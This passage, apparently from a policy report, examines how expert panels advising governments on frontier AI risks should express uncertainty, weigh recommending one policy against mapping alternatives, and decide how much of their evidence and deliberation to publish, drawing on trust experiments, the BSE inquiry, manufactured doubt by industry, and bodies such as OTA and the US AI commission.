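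Agreement does not persuade everyone either. In a study described in the review, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, possibly because it confirmed their suspicion that scientists collude. A unanimous AI panel could also lose support among readers who already think its members are closely connected.

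None of this is a good reason to hide a real disagreement. The UN panel has forty members, any of whom could tell a journalist about an argument the report left out. The review's four types do not separate experiments that explained a disagreement from those that only reported one, so the review cannot show whether readers would react better to "six of nine specialists expect this, for the following reason" than to "experts are divided".

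### When new evidence contradicts the advice

Most of these experiments measure trust immediately after people read a message, before any benefit of candour has had time to appear. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, measured trust twice. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other half read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure closer to 40%.

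The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the new figure, but fell further among people who had read the confident version, leaving a gap of *d* = 0.34. Their intention to get the vaccine also fell further, although the gap between the groups (*d* = 0.20) was small enough that chance could explain it.

The later figure of 40% also fell outside the cautious announcement's range, so the representative was wrong in both versions but kept more trust in the cautious one. This is useful for AI panels, whose intervals will sometimes miss. The cautious version also contained vague admissions of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that such admissions lowered trust, but here they did not visibly lower it at first. The range and reason given alongside them may explain this, but the experiment did not test those elements separately.

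*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, found the same protective effect with 800 people. It used a different announcement, in which a health authority denied any link between a vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. Both announcements were fictitious and were contradicted minutes later. Nobody knows whether a caveat still protects a panel when its advice to a minister is contradicted months later.

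Weaker evidence comes from people's reactions to real communication during the pandemic. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% reported that communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt key information was missing, including information about uncertainties. However, people's explanations of their own scepticism are not always reliable, and the survey did not include anyone whom confident messages had persuaded.

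### BSE and the missing caveat

British scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The government asked a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood whether the disease threatened people. Like today's AI panels, the working party had little direct evidence, and it reasoned partly from scrapie, a similar disease in sheep that was not known to infect humans. In February 1989 it reported that the risk to people was remote. It added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

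Ministers and officials repeated the finding for years and usually left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has killed 178 people in the UK.

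Ministers had believed the risk was remote, and the public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000, did not find that the government had lied. But Phillips concluded that ministers had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction, that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake, and that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. He also criticised people for citing the working party's provisional opinion as though it were scientific certainty.

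False reassurance did practical harm as well. The government had banned the riskiest cattle tissues from human food in 1989, but the inquiry found that nobody had properly explained the possible risk to the people who had to enforce such measures. Slaughterhouse staff who keep hearing that beef is safe have little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord. An AI company's staff might apply a government-required safeguard just as loosely if the government had announced that the model was safe.

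BSE is the standard example of why governments should admit uncertainty, but it supports the case less strongly than people often assume, because trust would probably have fallen in 1996 whatever ministers had said earlier. The experiment by Batteux and colleagues provides the comparison missing from the BSE case, between admitting uncertainty and not admitting it, though with much lower stakes.

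The panel had been candid, but its warning had little effect because it stood in a separate sentence that ministers could drop without misquoting anything. An AI panel cannot stop a minister from cutting a caveat, but it can make the cut more obvious by putting the caveat in the same sentence as the finding.

### Doubt as a product

Opponents of admitting uncertainty can point to industries that have exploited it. In 1969 an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The industry had spent the previous fifteen years funding research and publicising anything that seemed to leave the link between smoking and cancer unsettled. Fossil fuel interests later did something similar. In 1998 a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan in which victory meant that average citizens understood the uncertainties in climate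 science.

Some of these companies had good evidence of their own. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. In public, the company stressed how uncertain such forecasts were.

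Omitting caveats would not have stopped opponents from casting doubt on scientists' findings. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report stated plainly that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and the tobacco industry disputed it for decades. People who want to create doubt can fund a contrary study or find a dissenting professor. A report that conceals real uncertainty helps them, because they can expose what it left out.

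Precise numbers do not stop a determined opponent either, which limits how far the experiments apply. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that secondhand tobacco smoke causes lung cancer. Its analysis of American studies found that exposure raised the risk by 19%, with a 90% interval from 4% to 35%. Tobacco interests sued, complaining among other things that the agency had used a 90% interval instead of the more usual 95%. In 1998 a federal judge struck down the main chapters, partly on that ground. An appeals court reversed him in 2002, but only because the report was not the kind of decision a court could review. The agency would have been in a stronger position if it had chosen and explained its interval before it saw the data.

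Panels can also prepare readers for manufactured doubt. In two climate experiments that Gustafson and Rice list, portrayals of scientific disagreement made people think scientists were less certain, but warning them about such tactics in advance could remove the effect. An AI panel might prepare readers by stating which conclusions its uncertainty does not affect. For example, it could write that specialists disagree about how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, but not about whether the best models can answer difficult virology questions.

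### Trusted but less persuasive

A panel that is candid about uncertainty without losing trust could still have less influence than it would with a confident message. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared official messages written to persuade with balanced versions that gave both risks and benefits, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

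For COVID-19 vaccines, 1,959 people trusted the balanced and persuasive versions about equally, and their intention to get vaccinated did not differ between the two. For a new nuclear power station, 1,034 people found the balanced version more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.17) and thought better of whoever had produced it (*d* = 0.20), but those who read the persuasive version were more supportive of building the station.

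The nuclear result is the clearest experimental sign that trust and persuasion do not always go together. It calls for some caution because support was not one of the study's main measures. The researchers did not know what people thought beforehand, so they could not tell whether one text had raised support, the other had lowered it, or both. Lower support also does not mean that the balanced text failed, since its purpose was to inform, and some readers may have had good reason to change their minds after learning about the risks.

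In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who were initially sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power. About 14% of the vaccine sample were so favourable to begin with that they would trust the persuasive version slightly more. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, similarly expected stated uncertainty to reduce trust mainly when the evidence agreed with what the reader already believed. Candour may therefore help a panel with the readers it most needs to persuade while disappointing its supporters, who for an AI panel may include the people who campaigned for its creation.

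Other experiments suggest that stating a range can increase influence. In all but one of the relevant studies in Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were at least somewhat more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser added a confidence interval, though not every difference was statistically significant. These participants were trying to forecast accurately, so they had a reason to welcome information about likely error, whereas people deciding whether to support a power station were weighing arguments for and against it. A minister deciding about an AI model does some forecasting and some weighing of arguments.

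Confidence ratings seem to affect both trust and behaviour. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, people were less willing to wear eye protection against COVID-19 when told that the evidence for it was low quality rather than high quality. Differences in trust partly explained this effect. Ratings should have this effect, because weak evidence ought to persuade less. But an AI panel will have to rate many of its most important findings as low-confidence, so it will lose trust and influence this way more often than a panel on vaccines or climate.

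A cautiously worded finding may also reach fewer people. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that uncertain wording makes scientific messages spread less online. This matters less for a panel that reports directly to governments than for one that relies on public pressure.

### How officials read uncertainty

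Ministers and civil servants do not necessarily react as the public does. *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how they use confidence intervals. At workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, policymakers, practitioners and researchers estimated the effect of a development programme, saw the results of an evaluation, and then estimated the effect again. They changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval.

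A simple formula shows what it would mean to pay enough attention. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, the new estimate should be

w × (study result) + (1 − w) × (earlier estimate)

w = (earlier uncertainty)² ÷ ((earlier uncertainty)² + (study's standard error)²)

Suppose an official expects an AI model to raise novices' success rate by 2 percentage points, give or take 4, and a trial then finds a rise of 10 points. If the trial's standard error is 2 points, the weight on the trial, *w*, is 0.8 and the official should raise the estimate to 8.4 points. If the standard error is 8 points, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate should rise to 3.6. Someone who ignores the standard error will reach much the same estimate in both cases.

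If officials often overlook uncertainty intervals, the arguments for and against candour are both weaker. Officials who overlook an interval will not lose trust in the panel because of it, but they will not use it to hedge either. A panel could do the calculation for them and state the conclusion in words, for example that the new trial is too small to change the previous estimate by much.

Officials sometimes take precision into account. Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini (2021) found in *How Research Affects Policy* that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials valued studies with larger samples more. In a second experiment, they told mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This raised the share of municipalities using such letters by 10 percentage points. It is one of the few experiments to follow evidence through to a government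 decision, but the letters were cheap and simple, and the experiment did not vary how uncertainty was described.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals scenarios with likelihoods in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. Supporters of candour would see this as prudence, and opponents as delay. For AI, the same effect could make officials less willing to restrict a promising technology or less willing to let a company release it, depending on which they consider the risky action.

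Officials can also differ sharply from the people who usually take part in experiments. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti and colleagues showed policymakers and negotiators a range of model forecasts for global warming by 2100. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017) reports that the officials gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs, but moved closer to the forecasts if they also saw the individual models' estimates. European business students started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts than the officials did, and seeing the individual estimates made no difference to them.

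This is a strong reason not to design AI reports based on public surveys alone. It also gives some support for printing individual members' estimates beside a panel's range. Officials may trust a range more if they can see where it came from, although a set of climate models differs from a set of experts, who have reputations and employers.

The advisers who read reports on ministers' behalf might be an easier audience for a panel that admits uncertainty. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain, which is seldom true of frontier AI. It seems plausible that many of ministers' technical advisers are reflective thinkers, but the study does not show it.

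### One dilemma, two conclusions

Politicians and researchers already use uncertainty about AI to argue both for acting and for waiting. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made both arguments in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He wrote that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he also objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires large developers to be more open about their safety practices.

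In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more generally against drastic action. They argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take the risk more seriously and arrive at a similar test. Writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they discuss the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. Despite "substantial uncertainty", they want the US government to prepare now, but only with measures that would be cheap, or clearly useful, even if the danger never appeared. For example, they propose that AI companies publish more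 about how far they have automated their own research. They are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, but they want the government to be able to do it if necessary.

People who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is can still agree on some policies. They disagree about measures that would have large downsides if the danger turned out to be small, such as delaying a release. On these, a panel that admits uncertainty will probably strengthen whatever view a minister already holds. One experiment in Gustafson and Rice's review showed this pattern among the public. News of scientific disagreement about a vaccine's safety made supporters of vaccines more favourable and opponents less favourable.

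In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a high standard of proof can be self-defeating. If governments refuse to act without strong evidence, and companies hold much of the relevant information, the evidence may never appear. They argue that regulation should first aim to make companies produce and share it. A panel can support this aim, without taking sides on anything else, by stating which uncertainties exist because nobody knows the answer and which exist because a company has not released its data. Saying only "we do not know" when the developer does know helps a company that wants delay.

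### Which admissions are costly

The careful sentence about the trial with 153 novices contained three kinds of admission of uncertainty. The first was that AI "likely (66–100%)" gave novices some advantage. On the available evidence, a numerical range like this does little harm to public trust and may increase it. Adding a central estimate would reduce the risk to trust further.

The low confidence rating will probably make the finding less persuasive. The panel should accept that, because otherwise the finding would be more persuasive than the evidence justifies. It can reduce the effect by explaining the reason for the rating, as the draft did.

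The final sentence, "We do not know how much newer models would help", is the most open to attack. Like the sentence about storm surges, it is vague and has no upper limit, and an opponent can quote it alone. Since Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models have stopped making some of the old mistakes, the panel could at least write that they probably help more, by an unknown amount. This is just as honest and harder to use as an excuse for doing nothing.

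An unexplained split among the members would probably reduce public trust more than any of these. A confident finding that later proves wrong could reduce it even more, and a panel on frontier AI should expect some of its findings to be wrong.

These findings concern trust, mostly among the British and American public, and do not prove that trust leads to political influence. In the nuclear experiment, the more trusted message won less support, and no published study appears to have traced how a panel's caveats affected a government's decision. Researchers could adapt the Brazilian design by sending legislators' offices the same AI finding with differently worded caveats, then recording who asks for a briefing and who changes a bill. For now, a panel has good grounds to believe that admitting uncertainty carefully will not ruin its reputation, but no good evidence about whether it will increase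 or reduce the panel's influence on government.

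## Offering policy alternatives or recommending one course

After a panel explains how uncertain it is, a minister may still ask what to do. The panel can recommend one course, which the government can adopt and its opponents can attack. It can instead list alternatives and leave the decision to the minister, who may then not make one.

### The roles an expert can take

Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whose 2007 book *The Honest Broker* described four roles for experts. In a later summary, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke calls them ideal types.

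A "pure scientist" does research and takes no part in the decision. Pielke doubts that anyone stays in this role for long, because funders expect research to be useful. A "science arbiter" answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An arbiter could tell the minister, who has three weeks to decide, how often the new model solved virology problems, but would not volunteer an opinion about its release.

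An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice, often to a single course, such as delaying the model's release. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" tries to clarify the choice or widen it. The broker might point out that the company could also release the model with filters or only to approved laboratories, and would describe the likely consequences of each option. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go without telling them where they should. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* quotes him as adding that the decision-maker then narrows the options according to "his or her own preferences and values".

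Pielke considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as if it followed from science. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he accuses even the IPCC of doing this by slipping assumptions into its analysis. On an AI panel, a stealth advocate might say that "the science shows this model is not ready for release". No test can show that, because "ready" depends on how much danger the speaker would accept for the benefits.

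An expert's suitable role depends on the dispute. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. People in the tornado's path all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading. People who accept the same medical facts still disagree about abortion. Frontier AI raises both kinds of question. Almost everyone wants to stop novices from making dangerous viruses, so evidence of how much a model helps them do so is useful to all sides. But people can agree on that evidence and still disagree about how much medical research to give up for a small reduction in the risk.

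Pielke thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals, because each expert has biases and knows only part of the subject. He also accepts that a broker may be unnecessary when advocacy groups together already cover the options. In AI policy, companies argue for releasing models and campaigners argue for pausing development, so a panel would probably be most useful if it examined measures in between that have no organised supporters.

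### Mapping the options and their values

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, argue that experts cannot supply neutral facts and leave the values to politicians, because words such as "risk" and "efficiency" already contain value judgements. An earlier version of the paper, *Cartography of policy paths*, describes two common ways of dividing the work. Under the "technocratic" model, researchers choose both the goals and the means, and politicians turn them into law. Under the "decisionist" model, politicians choose the goals and researchers find the means.

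The decisionist model fails when the means have side effects that change people's minds about the goal, although it sounds more democratic. Edenhofer and Kowarsch imagine governments that want to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. Much of the new energy might come from crops, and growing them on a large scale could release greenhouse gases from the land and raise food prices. The governments would then have to add food security to their goals and might reconsider the 2°C limit.

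Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a government requires strict filters so that AI models give novices no help with dangerous viruses. If the filters also block vaccine researchers, some of them might switch to downloadable models that have no filters. The government might then decide to tolerate a little help for novices. Experts who had only looked for the strictest filter would not have raised that option.

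Edenhofer and Kowarsch want experts to act as mapmakers. Experts would first work with the people affected to define the problem, or set out rival definitions if people disagree. They would then explore several "pathways", each combining goals with measures to achieve them, and trace the consequences, including unintended ones. They would publish the map and state the value judgements behind each pathway. After a public debate, the government would choose, and experts would later study the actual effects of its measures.

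Under this approach, panel members need to agree only on the quality of the evidence about each pathway. The forty members of the UN panel may never agree on whether governments should license frontier models, but they might agree on what licensing would probably do. A minister who chose licensing could not claim that the science left no alternative.

The IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, which Edenhofer co-chaired, partly followed this approach in 2014. It compared the consequences of several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that researchers knew little about how existing climate policies had worked, and that some governments strongly opposed assessments of their policies. An AI panel would have even less evidence, because most rules for frontier models are only a few years old. It would also have less time, and a full map takes years,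 so the minister would have to rely on rough estimates, which Edenhofer and Kowarsch think can still help.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a panel does not know whether new AI models give novices serious help in making biological weapons. The government can wait for more evidence, require independent testing of every frontier model, or require a licence before each release. Harms are measured in arbitrary units and include everything the government wants to avoid, from deaths to lost medical research.

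| Course | Cost if serious uplift is absent | Cost if serious uplift is present | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Mandatory independent testing | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Licensing before release | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Regret is the cost of the chosen course minus the cost of the best course in the same circumstances. If serious uplift is present, waiting costs 100 and the best course, licensing, costs 20, so a government that waited has a regret of 80. If uplift is absent, waiting costs nothing and licensing costs 30, so a government that chose licensing has a regret of 30. Testing has the lowest maximum regret, 20. A government can choose the course with the lowest maximum regret without knowing how probable serious uplift is, which helps under deep uncertainty.

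If the panel can estimate the probability of serious uplift, *p*, the government can compare expected costs instead:

waiting = 100p

testing = 10(1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p

licensing = 30(1 − p) + 20p = 30 − 10p

Waiting and testing have the same expected cost when 100p = 10 + 30p, which gives a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. Testing and licensing have the same expected cost when 10 + 30p = 30 − 10p, which gives 50%. Waiting has the lowest expected cost below about 14%, testing from there to 50%, and licensing above 50%.

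The panel can report these thresholds without recommending a course. It can also tell the minister whether its members' disagreement affects the choice. If their estimates of the probability run from 20% to 40%, testing has the lowest expected cost whoever is right, and the minister need not wait for them to agree. If the estimates run from 5% to 60%, each of the three courses has the lowest expected cost on some member's estimate, and paying for another uplift trial may be worthwhile.

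The harm figures depend on value judgements, because someone has to decide how many units to assign to a death, a delayed vaccine or a company that moves abroad. A minister who puts the harm of waiting at 200 instead of 100 if uplift is present should switch to testing when the probability of uplift reaches about 6%. Another minister, who fears that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition and puts its harm at 50 instead of 30 if uplift is absent, should prefer testing to licensing until the probability reaches about 67%. Both could accept everything the panel wrote about novices and viruses and still choose differently.

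If the panel supplied the costs as well as the probability, it would in effect make the choice. It could instead ask ministers or parliament for the costs, or calculate the thresholds for several sets of costs and explain whose priorities each set reflects. The panel would still estimate the factual parts, such as how many months a licence would delay a release.

Even choosing a rule for comparing courses involves a value judgement. A government that wanted to minimise the worst possible cost would choose licensing, which never costs more than 30, although testing has the lowest maximum regret.

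### Who writes the menu

Whoever lists the options can influence the decision. Pielke's idea of the honest broker draws partly on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who, according to American Scientist, represents a view of democracy in which experts clarify the choices. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also quote Schattschneider, but for his claim that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

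In the invented example, suppose a panel member insists on adding a moratorium on new models, which would cost 60 if serious uplift is absent and 5 if it is present. The moratorium has the lowest expected cost only if the probability of uplift is above 67%. But adding it lowers the lowest possible cost if uplift is present from 20 to 5, which raises the largest regret for testing from 20 to 35, while the largest regret for licensing stays at 30. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will now choose licensing over testing, even if it would never consider a moratorium and has learned nothing new about uplift.

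Panels can also steer a choice through the options they list, without any arithmetic. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials like to offer a president nuclear war, present policy or surrender. Similarly, an AI panel that listed a total ban, mandatory testing and no rules at all would in effect be recommending testing.

To reduce this bias, Edenhofer and Kowarsch want policymakers and other interested groups to help select the pathways, which should include the main positions in the political dispute. This makes it harder for the experts to leave out an option they dislike, although well-funded groups can take part more easily than others. The panel could also publish the options it dropped and its reasons.

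Another objection is that a list of options can give a government an excuse not to act. A government has to accept, reject or visibly ignore a single recommendation, but it can respond to five options by ordering a study of all five. The best protection is to list waiting as an option and state its consequences. In the example, waiting is worse than any other course if serious uplift is present, so a minister who postpones the decision is taking an identifiable risk. The panel should also state when an option will expire. For instance, a licence can no longer control who gets a model once a company has published its weights.

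### What advisory bodies have done

The *International AI Safety Report*'s rule against recommending policy probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to nominate advisers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental commission to establish a scientific position on the risks and how to manage them, and named politicisation as one of the commission's main challenges. Bengio, a co-author, now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which avoids some of that danger by leaving the choice of policy to governments.

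The rule does not remove every value judgement from the report. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They had good reasons, including the high uncertainty about frontier risks and the UN panel's broader scope. But a government that relied on the report alone would learn more about preventing AI-assisted weapons than about protecting people from biased systems.

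The report also contains policy advice in a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. He writes that responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data are essential. The foreword is signed, so a careful reader can distinguish his priorities from the experts' findings.

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the best-known body to have offered options instead of recommendations. Congress created it in 1972 to advise congressional committees, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans governed it. Its reports typically set out several courses Congress could take and the likely effects of each.

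In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA became neutral because neutrality helped it survive. An agency that serves a president can gain by supporting the president's policies, but OTA depended on many committees and both parties, so it would have lost support by taking sides.

Yet Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers. Bimber thought the new leaders did this more to show that they would cut Congress's own spending than to punish OTA for bias. OTA was small enough to abolish outright. The leaders also cut committee staff and the budget of Congress's auditors, and some Republicans tried to save OTA.

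Bimber explains persuasively why OTA chose neutrality, but neutrality gave the agency little protection from closure. Democrats had controlled the House of Representatives for OTA's entire existence, and the agency closed under the first Republican majority it faced there. Some conservatives had distrusted it since 1984, when an OTA paper concluded that a near-perfect missile defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The finding was technical, but it undercut President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Neutrality probably limited the number of OTA's enemies without winning it many supporters who would fight for its budget.

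OTA's closure does not show that it lacked influence, since a government can close an advisory body because its advice matters too much, or keep funding one that everybody ignores. But offering a list of options does make influence harder to trace, because a legislator who adopts one can present it as their own idea.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended specific policies. Congress set it up in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long and included draft legislation that members of Congress could introduce.

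Congress enacted some of the commission's recommendations. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which followed the commission's interim reports, created a Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology and a task force to plan a national AI research resource. In 2022 Congress subsidised chip factories, as the commission had urged, but with a tax credit of 25% instead of the proposed 40%. In the years after the final report, Congress did not create the digital service academy or the White House technology council that the commission wanted. There appears to be no authoritative count of how many recommendations became law, and any count would depend on how to treat partial matches like the tax credit.

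Even if a recommendation becomes law, that does not prove the panel influenced it either. Senators introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories in June 2020, nine months before the panel's final report. When a panel drafts legislative text, researchers can at least compare it with the wording of later laws.

Schmidt's investments raised questions about whose interests the recommendations served. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, but it found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. The commission had called for much more public spending on AI, which could benefit such companies. If it had set out alternatives, readers could have compared its preferred course with others that offered AI investors less. However, a chair with investments can also influence which alternatives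 a report includes.

Advisers who recommend a course can still be open about their values. Fist and colleagues, for example, published the five criteria behind their 23 recommendations. These include not slowing the spread of existing AI capabilities and not disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. One group of recommendations is meant to extend the American lead over China. A European government could reject that aim and still use the proposals on reporting AI incidents. A panel can also limit itself to general principles, as the experts who advised California's governor did in 2025.

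### Whether advocacy costs experts their credibility

Scientists often avoid recommendations for fear that the public will stop trusting their evidence. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017, with more than 1,200 American adults. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes posts ranging from scientific information to endorsements of particular policies, including one that gave the pros and cons of two policy options.

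Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors, reports that participants found him equally credible when he described new evidence, discussed several policies, urged unspecified action or supported limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants. The post that came closest to honest brokering therefore gave him no visible advantage in credibility over most of the advocacy.

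The experiment tested a mild form of advocacy, since Wilson's posts promoted an interview that participants never saw, and none was openly partisan. In the publisher's announcement of the study, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warns against treating the study as a "green light" for scientists to say anything without considering the consequences.

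Other experiments suggest that credibility depends on what the scientist recommends. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist described only the dangers, or also proposed either a law to warn the public or a more controversial law to regulate or compel behaviour. The researchers later found errors in their data and published new figures in a 2019 *Correction*.

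Proposing compulsory annual flu shots lowered the scientist's score on the eight-point credibility scale by 0.38 points compared with giving information alone, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. On severe weather, proposing the warning law raised credibility by 0.28 points, and proposing the more controversial law raised it by 0.26. On climate change, proposing the warning law raised it by 0.30 points, and proposing the controversial law made no difference. Neither marijuana proposal had a clear effect.

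Participants recognised that a scientist who proposed a law was trying to persuade them, but this did not in itself lower the scientist's credibility. They cared more about whether the scientist wanted to serve the public. The flu-shot proposal made them doubt this, while both severe-weather proposals made them more confident of it. An AI panel that recommended independent testing might therefore keep its credibility more easily than one that recommended licensing, if the public saw licensing as a favour to large companies.

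How experts present a recommendation matters too. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, ran three experiments in Germany with about 2,000 people each, on school closures during the pandemic, domestic flights and the shooting of wolves. In each, a fictional scientist argued for one side. In the "epistocrat" version, he claimed that his findings settled the matter and politicians must follow the science. In the "honest broker" version, he reported the same findings and favoured the same policy, but acknowledged other considerations and called for an open debate.

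In the experiments on flights and wolves, the more open style raised trust in the scientist by 0.37 to 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. The gain came mostly from people who opposed his policy, among whom trust rose by 0.51 to 0.76 standard deviations. In the schools experiment, the average effects were too small to be statistically significant. When the scientist favoured opening schools, the more open style somewhat reduced trust in him among people who agreed with him.

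Post and Bienzeisler's experiments are good evidence against claiming that science dictates a policy, but they do not show that a panel should avoid recommendations. The scientist took a side in both versions, so the experiments did not compare a recommendation with a neutral list of options. They also did not measure whether readers changed their minds about the policy, and Post and Bienzeisler acknowledge that the more assertive scientist might have been more persuasive.

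All these experiments asked members of the public to judge a single scientist, but advisory panels are judged by governments, which can also close them. The United States voted against the UN panel's appointments even though the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. If the panel recommended licensing anyway, it would soon need some of the governments that had rejected its advice to renew its mandate.

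## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A government that dislikes its experts' findings can keep them from the public without closing the body that produced them. In June 2026 the White House told the American testing institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while security agencies set up a classified testing process. Secrecy has a real justification, since a test report can help an attacker, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the tests were any good.

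### Six levels of disclosure

A panel can publish only its conclusions, or it can include more detail, up to the record of each test run. Each added level of detail lets outsiders check more and can do a different kind of harm.

| What the panel discloses | What an outsider can then check | What harm could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | Whether later events bear them out | Attackers learn which model to use |
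| Sources | Whether the cited work supports the finding, and who produced it | Companies stop sharing private results |
| Test methods and sample sizes | Whether the test fits the threat, and whether chance could explain the result | Developers train models to pass the test |
| Reviewers' comments, with replies | Whether the panel answered its critics | Reviewers hold back criticism of governments or employers |
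| Records of deliberation | Whether a consensus text hides a dispute | Members speak less frankly |
| Raw results | Whether the scoring and arithmetic are right | Test questions, dangerous instructions or trade secrets leak |

Even a conclusion without technical details can be hazardous. The American institute CAISI wrote in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. The model never refused on ten tasks that involved writing attack code. These findings could lead a criminal to choose it, but a criminal could also learn this by trying a few models. A hospital's security staff probably would not do that, so publication seems to help defenders more. The balance would be different for a report that described a working way to get virus instructions out of a model.

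Reviewers' comments are safer to publish but take work to prepare. The IPCC releases them with the authors' replies, and its 2021 report on physical science received more than 78,000 comments. An AI panel that reports every year could publish its replies a few months after the report to avoid delaying it.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to go further and release meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence people submitted and its responses to expert feedback. The best evidence on how publishing deliberations affects discussion comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed would publish transcripts of their meetings after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then voiced less dissent from the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found more conformity, along with better preparation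 by less experienced members, and judged the overall effect positive. Reporting disagreements without naming anyone would avoid much of the pressure to conform.

A panel can also publish each model's score on each task while keeping the tasks private. Outsiders can then redo the calculations without being able to train a model on the questions.

### Checking a government test report

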